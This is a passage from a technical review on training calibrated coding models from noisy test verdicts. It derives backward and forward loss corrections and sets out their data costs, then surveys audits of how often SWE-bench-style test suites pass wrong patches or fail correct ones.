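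The same limit applies to comparing finished models. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves that the model with the best noisy score is always the best model if and only if the error rates are equal and uniform. In one example with unequal rates, the decision tree with the highest accuracy on noisy labels was 18% less accurate on clean labels than the best tree.

Symmetric losses are useful for ranking. Charoenphakdee and colleagues trained small networks on data in which 65% of the examples labeled positive and 45% of those labeled negative were truly positive. On a spam-detection dataset, a symmetric loss reached an AUC of 0.909, compared with 0.792 for the logistic loss, a form of the logarithmic score. A team that only wants to know which patches to check first might reasonably choose such a loss. However, the same loss did badly at classification with larger image networks.

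### Why robustness and calibration conflict

Olmin and Lindsten derive two general results from this conflict. One, proposition 3.4, is that a robust loss, meaning one whose optimum with clean labels is also optimal with noisy labels, is never strictly proper. They prove this by contradiction. A strictly proper loss has exactly one optimum, p with clean labels and q with noisy ones. If the loss were also robust, p would also be optimal with noisy labels, which is impossible when p and q differ.

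Proposition 3.5 shows that symmetric losses don't guarantee calibrated models, even though calibration doesn't require recovering p for each solution. With two classes, the optimum can take only two values, one for cases where p is above one half and one for cases where it is below, and the loss alone determines these values. They may match the frequencies in the two groups on one dataset. But if every p moved part of the way towards one half, the groups and the two values would stay the same while the frequencies changed, so the model would no longer be calibrated.

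A robust loss also doesn't reliably prevent overfitting. Olmin and Lindsten used the cross-entropy loss, the multiclass version of the logarithmic score, for the handwritten-digit networks that memorized their wrong labels. With the mean absolute error and random starting weights, accuracy on clean test data stayed high even with 30% or 50% of the labels flipped, so this loss looks robust.

They then trained with the mean absolute error again, but started from the weights of the networks that had memorized the labels. The retrained networks behaved much like the overfitted ones and reached a lower training loss than the randomly started networks, which had therefore become stuck before reaching the lowest loss. The theory of robust losses is about networks that reach the lowest loss, so it can't explain why the ones that got stuck worked well.

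The most serious counterexample is *L_DMI* (2019), which introduces a loss that works with unequal error rates even when they are unknown. For yes-or-no outcomes, this loss equals −log |Cov(r, outcome)|, where the covariance measures how closely the statements and outcomes move together across the whole dataset. Test errors multiply the covariance by J, which the logarithm turns into an added constant, so the optimum stays the same.

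But the covariance is largest when the model predicts 100% for every solution with an above-average chance of being correct and 0% for all others. These are again yes-or-no answers, with the cut-off at the average, the only cut-off that Menon and colleagues found usable without knowing the error rates. Olmin and Lindsten confirm that this loss neither recovers the true probabilities nor guarantees calibration.

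Changing the loss can't solve this problem, because no loss can supply the missing information about the error rates α and β. Suppose a group of solutions passes 73% of the time. Then 90% of them are correct under the running example's error rates, 60% under the lax suite's, and 73% if the tests are perfect. If the verdicts are all the training data contains, the data can look identical in all three cases, so any given loss computed from statements and verdicts leads to the same trained model in each. That model's statement can be right in at most one of the three cases.

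## How can known error rates be used to correct the training signal?

A team can't determine the error rates α and β from test verdicts alone, but if it has measured both by other means, it can apply them to the finished predictions, to the penalty, or to the stated probability just before scoring. If the errors are class-conditional, all three methods are meant to estimate the success probability p, but they behave differently with limited data and with confident predictions. The rest of this section assumes the code is fixed, so training changes only the stated probabilities.

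### Converting the predictions after training

The simplest method is to train on the verdicts as if they were true, then convert each predicted pass probability q into a success probability p = (q − α)/J. In the running example (α = 0.10, β = 0.20, J = 0.70), a predicted pass probability of 73% becomes a success probability of 90%.

A real model only approximates q, and dividing by J magnifies its errors. If the model is 3 points off, the converted figure is 4.3 points off when J is 0.7 and 30 points off when J is 0.1. The model may also predict a pass probability that no solution can have. A prediction of 85% converts to 107%, and one of 5% converts to −7%, so the team has to clip the results to between 0% and 100%.

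Clipping a converted probability that is below 0% or above 100% always moves it closer to the truth, but it can bias averages. Suppose the model predicts 76% for half of a group of certainly correct solutions and 84% for the other half, and the average of 80% is right. These predictions convert to 94% and 106%, which average 100%, as they should. Clipping the 106% to 100% lowers that average to 97%.

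Conversion needs no retraining, so a team that revises its estimates of α and β only has to recompute the converted probabilities. But the model still outputs 73%, so every user has to know about the conversion. The pass probability q can also be harder to learn than the success probability p. Suppose p follows an S-shaped logistic curve from 0 to 1 as tasks get easier. A logistic model can fit that curve exactly, but it can't fit q, which levels off at 10% and 80%. A large network can learn either shape with enough data.

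### Correcting the penalty

In *Learning with Noisy Labels*, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013) change the penalty so that label errors cancel on average. Write S₁ for the penalty that a stated probability r deserves if the code is correct, and S₀ for the penalty it deserves if the code is wrong. For the Brier score, S₁ = (1 − r)² and S₀ = r². Training can't see which of the two applies, so it needs a penalty A for a pass and a penalty B for a fail that average out correctly in both cases:

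(1 − β)A + βB = S₁ for correct code,

αA + (1 − α)B = S₀ for wrong code.

These are two equations with two unknowns, and their solution is

A = [(1 − α)S₁ − βS₀]/J,

B = [(1 − β)S₀ − αS₁]/J.

This is the backward correction, so called because it goes one step back through the noise, from the verdict to the truth.

Substitution proves that it is unbiased. Correct code passes with probability 1 − β and fails with probability β, so its average penalty is

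{(1 − β)[(1 − α)S₁ − βS₀] + β[(1 − β)S₀ − αS₁]}/J.

The S₀ terms cancel, which leaves [(1 − α)(1 − β) − αβ]S₁/J. The bracket equals 1 − α − β = J, so the average is S₁. The same steps for wrong code give S₀. Whatever probability the model states, the corrected penalty therefore equals, on average, the penalty based on true correctness. If the original rule is strictly proper, only stating p minimizes the expected penalty.

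If a model predicts a 90% chance of success for a patch that is 90% likely to be correct, its corrected Brier penalty is −0.22 when the patch passes and 0.92 when it fails. Since 73% of such patches pass, the penalty averages 0.09, the same average as grading against the truth. A prediction of 73% averages 0.119, so the accurate prediction scores better with the correction. The negative penalty for a pass is odd but necessary to compensate for the correct patches that fail.

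Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, applied the same formula to forecasting, where the person paying for forecasts may have only an unreliable report of what happened. A later version, *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2023), states the condition for strict properness, which is that the forecaster's information must be independent of the errors in the report once the truth is fixed. For code, this means that once it is fixed whether the code is correct, nothing the model sees may help it predict when the tests will err. The formula also works when J is negative, and fails only at J = 0.

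*A Theory of Learning with Corrupted Labels* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2018) traces the idea to work by Kearns in 1998 and extends it to any known corruption that has a mathematical inverse. The framework also covers missing labels, so it could handle a test suite that sometimes crashes without a verdict.

For the Brier score, a little algebra shows what the correction removes. The average score against the verdict is

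J(r − p)² + (α + β)(r − c)² + terms that don't depend on r,

where c = α/(α + β) is the crossing point from earlier, one third in the running example. The uncorrected score pulls the model towards p with strength 0.7 and towards one third with strength 0.3. Liu and Helmbold (2019), in *Online Learning Using Only Peer Prediction*, derive this expression for equal error rates, where the second pull is towards one half. The backward correction deletes the second pull and divides by J to restore the first to full strength.

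Natarajan and colleagues show that giving passes and fails suitable weights corrects yes-or-no decisions, but this doesn't produce calibrated probabilities. In the running example, passes get weight 0.55 and fails 0.45. With these weights on the Brier score, the best-scoring prediction for a patch with a 90% chance of being correct is 77%.

### Debiased labels and proxy scores

Both backward penalties fit into one formula, S₀ + d(S₁ − S₀), where

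d = (z − α)/J.

With y in place of d, this would be the ordinary penalty against the truth. The backward correction therefore amounts to replacing the unknown y with d, the debiased label. In the running example a pass counts as (1 − 0.10)/0.70 = 1.286 and a fail as −0.10/0.70 = −0.143. A solution with p = 0.6 passes 52% of the time, so its average label is

0.52 × 1.286 − 0.48 × 0.143 = 0.60.

*Loss factorization, weakly supervised learning and label noise robustness* (2016) derives the equivalent label for data coded as −1 and +1.

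The label of 1.286 is valid even though correctness can't exceed 1. A label that depends only on the verdict and averages to y has to satisfy the two equations above with S₁ = 1 and S₀ = 0. These equations have only one solution, and unless the tests are perfect, at least one of its two values lies outside the range from 0 to 1.

The idea of putting a stand-in for the outcome into a proper scoring rule predates surrogate scoring rules. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) presents a way to score forecasts before the outcome is known, such as forecasts of whether people will have traveled to Mars by 2030. It replaces the outcome in the quadratic rule (the Brier score with its sign reversed) with a proxy, and proves that the resulting rule is strictly proper if and only if the proxy's average equals the true probability. This is because the average of (r −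 proxy)² is the squared distance from the forecast r to the proxy's mean, plus the proxy's variance, which doesn't depend on r.

Their proxies are forecasts between 0 and 1. The one they tested averages a crowd's forecasts and pushes the result towards the nearer extreme, so that 70% becomes 84%. They accept that such a proxy will be slightly biased in practice. A raw test verdict fails their condition because its average is q. The debiased label meets it exactly if α and β are right, but it can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. The score (r − d)² differs from the backward Brier score only by d² − d, which doesn't depend on r, so the two train a model identically.

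### Correcting the stated probability

The forward correction leaves the verdict alone and adds the noise to the prediction. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, developed it alongside the backward version for neural networks with any number of classes. With two classes, training converts the stated success probability r into the pass probability

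s = α + J·r

and scores s against the verdict. A model that says 90% gets the score for 73%.

If J isn't zero, the best statement is p. A strictly proper rule gives its best expected score only when s = q. Since s = α + J·r and q = α + J·p, this happens only when r = p.

Patrini and colleagues point out that the forward correction has a weaker guarantee than the backward correction. The backward score has the right average for every statement, while the forward score only has its optimum in the right place. But the forward correction has the advantage of never dividing by J. The model learns to undo the noise because the converted r has to match the verdicts.

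The change to a training program can be tiny. ConfTuner, the method from the first section, reads off the weights w₀ to w₁₀₀ that a language model gives to the confidence levels from 0 to 100. A forward-corrected version of its loss would be

w₀(z − 0.100)² + w₁(z − 0.107)² + … + w₁₀₀(z − 0.800)².

The corrected loss differs from the original only in its constants. It is lowest when all the weight is on the level nearest to p, so the model would state 90 for a patch that is 90% likely to be correct, even though such patches pass 73% of the time.

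A team can also check progress without true labels by computing the corrected score on verdicts it held out from training, as Patrini and colleagues did to monitor their training runs.

### With the Brier score, the two corrections are the same

The forward Brier score is (α + J·r − z)². Taking J out of the bracket gives

(α + J·r − z)² = J²(r − d)²,

with d the debiased label from before. Since (r − d)² is the backward Brier score plus a term without r,

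forward score = J² × backward score + a term that doesn't depend on r.

In the running example J² is 0.49, so every forward training step points in the same direction as the backward step and is about half as long. The two corrections also have the same optimum on any dataset, even a small one, and for any model, even one too simple to represent p.

The factor J² matters in two situations. The first is when a training run adds the calibration score to another objective, such as a reward for correct answers. The forward version then gives calibration about half the influence that the backward version does. The second is when J is small. At J = 0.1, a single verdict moves the model 100 times as far under the backward correction as under the forward one, so a learning rate that suits one will be far too high or too low for the other. Many training algorithms rescale their steps automatically,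 though, which would remove most of this difference.

### With the logarithmic score, they differ

The backward logarithmic score is −d log r − (1 − d) log(1 − r). After a pass, 1 − d is negative (−0.286 in the running example), so the second term falls without limit as r approaches 1, which rewards the model for pushing r towards 1. The forward score is the usual logarithmic penalty applied to s, which stays between 0.10 and 0.80.

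| Stated probability | Backward, pass | Backward, fail | Forward, pass | Forward, fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 90% | −0.52 | 2.62 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 99% | −1.30 | 5.26 | 0.23 | 1.58 |
| 99.9% | −1.97 | 7.89 | 0.22 | 1.61 |

The backward log penalties are correct on average over many verdicts, but in a small sample their average can fall without limit. Suppose that nine of ten similar solutions pass. Their average debiased label is 1.14, which no probability can match. The average backward log penalty is −0.21 at r = 90%, −0.65 at 99% and −1.32 at 99.99%, and it keeps falling as r approaches 100%. The forward score and the backward Brier score both have finite minimums at 100%, which is also the prediction that post-hoc conversion gives after clipping.

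Natarajan and colleagues prove that the backward correction keeps the logistic loss convex, so the loss has no false minima as a function of the model's raw output before conversion to a probability. But a convex function can still decrease without limit, as this one does after a pass. A large network that can treat each solution separately can therefore lower its loss without limit by memorizing the verdicts, even without an unlucky sample.

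The forward penalty can't exceed −log α = 2.30 after a pass or −log β = 1.61 after a fail, so it no longer penalizes justified confidence more and more severely, as the logarithmic score did in the previous section. The first limit disappears if tests never pass wrong code, and the second disappears if they never fail correct code.

The limits also weaken the penalty for overconfidence. If a patch has a 90% chance of being correct and the model predicts 99%, its average penalty is 0.144 above the optimum under the backward correction but only 0.011 under the forward one. If the model predicts 50%, the figures are 0.368 and 0.161. The two corrections are therefore not rescaled versions of each other for the logarithmic score, although they are for the Brier score. Under the forward logarithmic score, unjustified near-certainty is penalized only slightly, and training may need a lot of data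 to remove it.

Even so, the forward version seems the better choice for the logarithmic score. Minimizing it is maximum likelihood estimation on the verdicts, which makes the most efficient use of large samples if the model can represent the true probabilities.

Forward-corrected models can still overfit. *Label Noise* (2023) proposes limiting how far the training loss can fall, because noisy labels set a minimum average loss for any predictor that hasn't memorized them. In the running example, this minimum is 0.325 for code that is certainly wrong and higher for all other code. A model that memorizes the verdicts, predicting 100% for every pass and 0% for every fail, has a loss of only 0.22 on each pass and 0.11 on each fail. An average training loss below 0.325 over many solutions is therefore a sign of memorization.

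### The cost in data

A correction removes the bias but can't restore the information that test errors destroyed. Liu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed statement r, the variance of the backward-corrected score is

q(1 − q)(S₁ − S₀)²/J².

This follows from the formula S₀ + d(S₁ − S₀), where d is the only random term and has variance q(1 − q)/J². If a patch has a 90% chance of being correct and the model predicts 90%, the corrected Brier score has a variance of 0.257, compared with 0.058 for a Brier score computed from the patch's true correctness. Estimating the average score with the same precision therefore takes about 4.5 times as many graded solutions when using the corrected score.

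The last two columns of this table give that multiple for different test suites.

| Test suite | J | Label for a pass | Label for a fail | Data needed at p = 0.9 | Data needed at p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1× | 1× |
| Running example | 0.70 | 1.29 | −0.14 | 4.5× | 3.2× |
| Lax (α = 0.40, β = 0.05) | 0.55 | 1.09 | −0.73 | 3.5× | 9.1× |
| α = β = 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.75 | −0.75 | 16× | 16× |
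| α = β = 0.45 | 0.10 | 5.50 | −4.50 | 276× | 276× |

The amount of data needed depends on more than J. The lax suite has a lower J than the running example but needs less data for code that is probably correct, because it seldom fails such code. For code that is probably wrong, it needs almost three times as much.

The multiple is largest where the true label is nearly certain, because true labels hardly vary there but the verdicts still do. In the running example, it is 34 at p = 0.99.

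Post-hoc conversion also makes estimates noisier. For a group of similar solutions, it gives (pass rate − α)/J, which is the average debiased label. With 100 solutions at p = 0.9, the standard error is 6.3 points, compared with 3.0 points for true labels. The forward correction gives the same estimate for such a group, so its smaller penalties don't make it more precise.

For whole models, the main error term in the learning guarantee of Natarajan and colleagues similarly grows in proportion to 1/J, so when J halves, keeping that term constant takes roughly four times as much data. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable graders in reinforcement learning, also warns that the backward correction becomes noisy as J shrinks. It adds that in reinforcement learning, both corrections have to be applied after the scores in a group are normalized, because normalizing afterwards would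 cancel them.

One remedy is to correct only partially. Patrini and colleagues suggest mixing the table of error rates with a perfect grader's before inverting it. In the running example, an even mix would halve both rates, to 0.05 and 0.10, and raise J to 0.85. The labels would become less extreme, but a patch with a 90% chance of being correct would get a prediction of 80%. That is better than the 73% it would get without correction but still wrong, so partial correction only makes sense when data is too scarce for the full correction. Mistaken estimates of α and β bias the result in much the same way.

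### How the corrections did in experiments

Patrini and colleagues flipped labels in standard datasets at known rates and measured accuracy on clean test data. Their movie-review task is the closest to test verdicts because it has two classes and unequal error rates. In the noisiest setting, 5% of the labels in one class and 40% in the other were wrong, which corresponds to α = 0.05 and β = 0.40. The table shows the accuracy of models trained with the logarithmic loss.

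| Task and noise | Clean labels | Noisy, uncorrected | Backward | Forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, simple network (5% and 40%) | 86.7% | 58.1% | 82.1% | 80.9% |
| Movie reviews, recurrent network (5% and 40%) | 87.8% | 71.4% | 83.6% | 84.7% |
| CIFAR-10 images (20% in five classes) | 90.1% | 89.0% | 84.4% | 89.9% |
| CIFAR-10 images (60% in five classes) | 90.1% | 53.6% | 74.3% | 87.6% |
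| CIFAR-100 images (20% in every class) | 68.5% | 63.5% | 53.8% | 68.1% |

Both corrections recovered most of the lost accuracy on movie reviews. On images, the forward correction did nearly as well as training on clean labels, but the backward correction did worse than no correction at the lower noise level. This fits the instability of the backward logarithmic score, although each image result comes from a single training run.

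The gains on movie reviews don't show that a corrected loss beats converting the predictions after training. At those error rates, an uncorrected model that has learned q classifies a review as positive only when p is above 0.82. Moving the cut-off after training might have recovered much of the accuracy, but the comparison didn't include that. It also measured accuracy, not calibration, so the support for calibrated probabilities comes mainly from the proofs.

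Real label errors were harder to correct. Clothing1M contains a million clothing photos with unreliable labels, and Patrini and colleagues estimated the error rates from 50,000 photos that also had checked labels. Accuracy was 68.9% without correction, 69.1% with backward correction and 69.8% with forward correction. Training on the 50,000 checked labels alone gave 75.2%, and using them to fine-tune the forward-corrected model gave 80.4%. A team that uses careful reviews to measure α and β should probably train on those reviews as well.

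### Reweighting without the error rates

*LWCal* introduces a recalibration method that needs neither known error rates nor true labels. It first measures how strongly each grade contradicts the model's prediction, and gives stronger contradictions less weight, down to a minimum of 0.05. For example, a fail on a case that the model rated 90% gets a low weight. The method then fits a rising curve from stated to corrected probabilities, and low-weight cases have little effect on the fit.

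In tests on nine small tabular datasets with artificially flipped labels, the method reduced the average calibration error of random forests from 0.188 to 0.113. Ordinary recalibration with the same kind of curve reduced it to 0.147, and fitting the same curve to clean labels reduced it to 0.057. With the method, the error fell from 0.158 to 0.053 when 10% of the labels were wrong, but rose from 0.185 to 0.198 when 40% were wrong.

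The results were much weaker when the error rates were unequal, as they are likely to be for tests. When positive labels flipped more often than negative ones, LWCal's calibration error was 0.146, about the same as ordinary recalibration's 0.144, and its logarithmic score was worse than with no adjustment. A variant that moves back towards the original predictions when many grades contradict them did better on both measures, with a calibration error of 0.132.

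LWCal assumes that a grade is probably wrong when the model strongly disagrees with it. For example, the model might rate 100 solutions at 90%, of which 73 pass. If each fail gets the minimum weight of 0.05 and each pass gets 0.5, the weight of a case with a typical contradiction, the weighted pass rate is 96%. The true success rate is 90% if the tests have the running example's error rates and 73% if they are perfect, but LWCal gives 96% in both cases because it never uses α or β.

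LWCal is a poor fit for coding agents as overconfident as those that Kaddour and colleagues tested, because it would discount many of the fails that expose the overconfidence. The cautious variant returns entirely to the original predictions when at least 41% of the grades are either fails where the model predicted a chance of success above 50% or passes where it predicted one below 50%. That would probably happen here, leaving the agents as overconfident as before.

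## How often do real test suites pass wrong code and fail correct code?

The corrections need the false-pass rate α and the false-fail rate β, but most audits of test suites report something else. The study by Yu and colleagues shows how much the choice of quantity matters. They took the patches that 30 leading agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that engineers had screened for unfair tests, and graded the passing ones again with stronger tests. The same 2,184 newly rejected patches give four different error figures:

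| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks whose tests let a wrong patch pass | 251 of 500 tasks | 50% |
| Share of wrong patches that pass (α) | 2,184 of 6,143 wrong patches | 36% |
| Share of passing patches that are wrong | 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches | 20% |
| Share of all attempts that are wrong but pass | 2,184 of 15,000 attempts | 15% |

Only the second figure belongs in a correction formula. Calculating it means treating the 2,184 newly rejected patches and the 3,959 that had failed the original tests as wrong, which is accurate only if the stronger tests are right and the original tests failed no correct patches.

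### Converting between the quantities

Let P be the share of all attempts that are correct and Q the share that pass. Let W be the share of all attempts that are wrong but pass, and V the share that are correct but fail. As before, a is the share of passing solutions that are wrong and b the share of failing solutions that are correct. Then

W = α(1 − P) = aQ,

V = βP = b(1 − Q),

P = Q − W + V.

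Solving for the two error rates gives

α = W/(1 − Q + W − V),

β = V/(Q − W + V).

When half of the solutions in the running example are correct, Q is 45%, W is 5% and V is 10%. The formulas then give the correct values, α = 0.05/0.50 = 0.10 and β = 0.10/0.50 = 0.20.

Each formula contains both W and V. An audit that checks only passing patches measures W, so it can't determine α without an assumption about V.

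The share of tasks with flawed tests is not enough to calculate β, the fraction of correct solutions that tests reject, because β also depends on how often each flawed test rejects correct code. Suppose that 20 of 100 tasks have a test that can reject correct code, and that correct solutions are spread evenly over the tasks. Then β is 2% if each flawed test rejects one correct solution in ten, and 20% if each rejects all of them.

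### The top agent on SWE-bench Verified

Yu and colleagues had GPT-5 write new tests for the code around each developer's fix. The model then put small faults into the fix and wrote tests to catch the faulty versions that still passed. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2% under the resulting tests.

The drop gives W = 0.166, so 0.166/0.788 = 21% of the agent's passing patches are wrong. If the stronger tests are right and the original tests failed no correct patches, then 37.8% of all the agent's patches are wrong, and the original tests pass α = 0.166/0.378 = 44% of those wrong patches.

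Using 21% instead of 44% for α would make the corrected estimate too high. With β = 0, a pass rate of 78.8% converts to 62% correct if α is 0.44, but to 73% if α is mistakenly set to 0.21.

The two assumptions affect α in opposite directions. If a quarter of the patches that failed the original tests were correct, fewer patches would be wrong overall and α would rise to 51%. If half of the newly rejected patches were correct, α would fall to 28%.

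A suite's α also depends on the agent, because agents write different kinds of wrong patches. The runner-up's score fell from 77.4% to 65.4%, which makes its α 35% on the same tasks with the same tests.

### Other counts of wrong code that passes

UTBoost, an earlier method for adding tests, rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 passing patches, which would put α at 2.6% instead of 36%. An audit counts only the errors it finds, so a low figure may mean that the search missed many.

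Wang, Pradel and Liu, whose study of SWE-bench came up in the first section, used two methods to look for wrong patches among 877 that had passed. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the counts. When the researchers ran all of the project's own tests, 68 patches failed. Generated tests then showed that another 215 behaved differently from the developer's fix. The researchers checked 77 suspicious patches by hand and found that 22 were wrong and 4 were correct. The other 51 remained uncertain, often because nobody had specified what the code should do in that case. If that sample is typical of the 215, between 15% and 31% of all passing patches are wrong, depending on whether the uncertain ones are counted as wrong.

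The most relevant audit for training examines SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding agents. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,854 distinct test-passing patches written by a small model and had two larger models judge them. They counted a patch as wrong only if both models judged it wrong and a script showed that it broke behavior shared by the original code and the developer's fix. This rule classified 26% of the patches as wrong and left another 37% undetermined, partly because it can't catch a patch that breaks no existing behavior but only partly fixes the bug.

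Maintainers reviewed 265 passing patches by five models for METR. About 56% of the models' patches passed the tests, and the share that maintainers would merge was about 24 percentage points lower, after adjusting for noise in the reviews. Because maintainers judged whether they would merge a patch, some of these false passes are untidy rather than wrong.

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), which asks models to repair programs with planted bugs, reports a much lower false-positive rate of 1.85% for its tests. The rate is low largely because a planted bug enters the benchmark only if the existing tests catch it, so a wrong repair can pass only if it is wrong in some way those tests miss. Many of the programs are also short, self-contained exercises.

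The next table converts these results to α, assuming no false fails.

| Audit | Pass rate | Passing patches that are wrong | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, 30 agents | 74% | 20% | 36% |
| UTBoost's tests, same patches | 74% | 1% | 3% |
| Zhang and colleagues, SWE-Gym | 50% | 26–63% | 21–39% |
| METR, merge standard | 56% | 43% | 35% |
| *Precise Debugging Benchmark* | 58–79% | about 2% | 2–8% |

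The last row gives a range because the 1.85% could be a share of wrong patches, of passing patches or of all attempts. The SWE-Gym result is a range because the undetermined patches may or may not be wrong. It counts each distinct patch once, even if the model wrote it more than once.

For patches to real repositories, the running example's α of 0.10 looks too low. Three audits using different methods put it between about 0.2 and 0.4. UTBoost's 3% reflects its own method more than the quality of the tests.

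### Stronger tests aren't the truth either

Most of these estimates count a patch as wrong when a stricter check rejects it, but those checks are sometimes wrong too. Researchers in automated program repair were generating extra tests to expose wrong patches years before language models wrote patches. To check code written by language models, the 2023 project EvalPlus expanded the tests for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, 80-fold.

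MBPP, another set of short Python problems, also has an extended test suite. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) compared the original and extended tests as training signals. *Checking the Checkers* reports that the original tests accepted 15.3% of the samples that the extended tests rejected, but only about half of that 15.3% were wrong on inspection.

Suppose the extended tests reject 1,000 samples. The original tests accept 153 of them, and about 77 of those are wrong. If the other 847 are all wrong, α is 77/924, or about 8%, which is about half the 15.3% obtained by treating all 1,000 rejected samples as wrong.

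Yu and colleagues had the same problem. When they inspected their new tests by hand, they found that 53 of the 500 tasks had tests that a patch could pass only by matching a peculiarity of the developer's fix, such as the exact wording of an error message. They corrected these tests before computing the main results. If the 53 tasks keep their original tests, the number of newly rejected patches drops from 2,184 to 1,683 and α from 36% to 30%. Yu and colleagues report 53 in 500 as a false-negative rate of 10.6%. As Wu and colleagues point out, this is a share of tasks, and the share of correct patches that the uncorrected new tests would have rejected could be quite different.

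For SWE-Gym, two of the researchers checked 15 of the patches that the audit had labeled wrong, without knowing its verdicts. One judged 10 of them incorrect and the other 12. If those rates hold for all the patches labeled wrong, the 26% falls to about 17% to 21%. However, each researcher also rejected one of 15 patches that the audit had labeled correct.

Sometimes the older labels are wrong. Wu and colleagues describe a study of Java repairs in which generated tests contradicted the labels of 16 of 257 patches labeled correct. Ten of those labels were wrong, and the other six contradictions were false alarms.

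### Correct code that fails

Evidence on β is thinner, and most of it counts flawed tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI picked the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% the tests required details of one implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for behavior that was missing from the task description. In one such task, from the mathematics library SymPy, the developer's change fixed three issues and the hidden tests cover all three, but the agent sees only one of the issues.

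OpenAI chose these tasks because models failed them, so the 59.4% rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If the tests for those 82 tasks rejected every correct patch, the tests for the other tasks rejected none, and correct patches were spread evenly over all 500 tasks, β would be about 16%.

But a model can still pass flawed tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it mentioned a parameter that the tests require but the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. It seemed to know the parameter from Django's release notes. A model that remembers the original fix can pass tests that reject equally good patches by others, so its β is lower.

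METR's maintainers reviewed 31 failing patches from 27 tasks and found valid patches among them for only one task (3.7%). This figure measures something closer to b, the share of failing patches that are correct, than to β. It can be consistent with OpenAI's result, because a test can be unfair to some correct patches even if the patches that actually failed it were wrong. The maintainers also applied the stricter merge standard, and with only 27 tasks, the true share could be nearly 20%.

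SWE-Bench Pro is a newer benchmark with 731 public tasks, larger code changes and more detailed instructions. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026), an automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then reviewed the tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Reviews by five engineers per task found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarizes the share of broken tasks as about 30%.

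"Broken" tasks include those where overly strict tests or missing requirements make correct code fail, and those where tests check too little and let wrong code pass. The engineers said tests that checked too little were the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents said this of 4.1%. Both groups reviewed only the same 286 flagged tasks, so neither figure includes flaws that the filter missed.

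Zhang and colleagues searched SWE-Gym for checks that reject correct fixes. When either of their two judging models flagged a check as suspect, that model had to write a reasonable alternative fix and show that the tests rejected it. They found such a check in 55% of 2,001 tasks, most often in tasks that the small model never solved. In one task, from a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services, 30 of 40 attempts made the requested change but failed because the test also required a second feature not mentioned in the issue.

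They also measured how much these checks reduced the number of passes. When they added the missing requirement to the descriptions of 154 tasks, the small model passed an average of 2.1 more of its eight attempts per task. On tasks they remeasured without changes, the average stayed the same.

In a second experiment, the researchers removed the disputed checks and reran the failed attempts from two training runs. Of these, 706 now passed, or 3.4% of all attempts in the two runs. About 52% of all attempts had passed originally. If a quarter of those passes were wrong, β is roughly 8%. It could be higher, because the researchers couldn't remove nearly half of the disputed checks, or lower, because some of the 706 may pass only because the remaining tests are weak. Combined with the α in the table, this gives a J between 0.5 and 0.7 for a real training set.

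### Datacurve's two percentages

VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* (2026) describes how the company Datacurve measured both kinds of error on SWE-Bench Pro and on its own benchmark, DeepSWE. Datacurve drew 30 random tasks from each benchmark, ran ten model configurations three times, and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the problem. SWE-Bench Pro's tests "accepted wrong implementations 8.5% of the time" and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. For DeepSWE, the figures were 0.3% and 1.1%.

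The most natural reading is that these are α and β, but "of the time" could also be read in two other ways. The table shows what each reading would mean for SWE-Bench Pro if half of all attempts were correct.

| The percentages are shares of | α | β | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patches and correct patches | 0.085 | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| Passing patches and failing patches | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| All attempts, in both cases | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.35 |

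A patch with a 50% chance of passing the tests has a 61% chance of being correct under the first reading and a 94% chance under the last.

Arithmetic counts against the last reading. Thirty tasks, ten configurations and three runs make 900 attempts, and no whole number out of 900 rounds to 8.5%, since 76 gives 8.4% and 77 gives 8.6%. Datacurve may have dropped some runs, so this isn't conclusive. A J of 0.68 is the better guess, but anyone using it in a correction should get the underlying counts first.

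Datacurve also has a commercial interest in DeepSWE looking better than SWE-Bench Pro, and it relied on a model to judge whether code was correct. Models can disagree widely on this. When Zhang and colleagues had Claude and GPT models label the same 1,854 passing patches, Claude labeled 705 incorrect and GPT labeled 1,088 incorrect. On DeepSWE, Datacurve's judge hardly ever disagreed with the tests, so it probably makes few mistakes when the task is clear. SWE-Bench Pro's instructions are often incomplete, so a judge could make more mistakes there. Still, OpenAI's audit supports the finding that SWE-Bench Pro's tests often reject correct code.

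### Tests that models write

A team without developers' tests could have a model write them. *SWEPATCHTEST* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tried this on 619 tasks, running each model's tests on a fixed pool of 82,579 patches and comparing the results with the official tests' verdicts. The resulting percentages therefore measure the same quantities as α and β, except that they use the official verdict in place of the truth.

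| Model that wrote the tests | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 88.6% | 50.2% | 0.39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1% | 76.5% | 0.51 |
| Kimi K3 | 80.2% | 40.6% | 0.21 |

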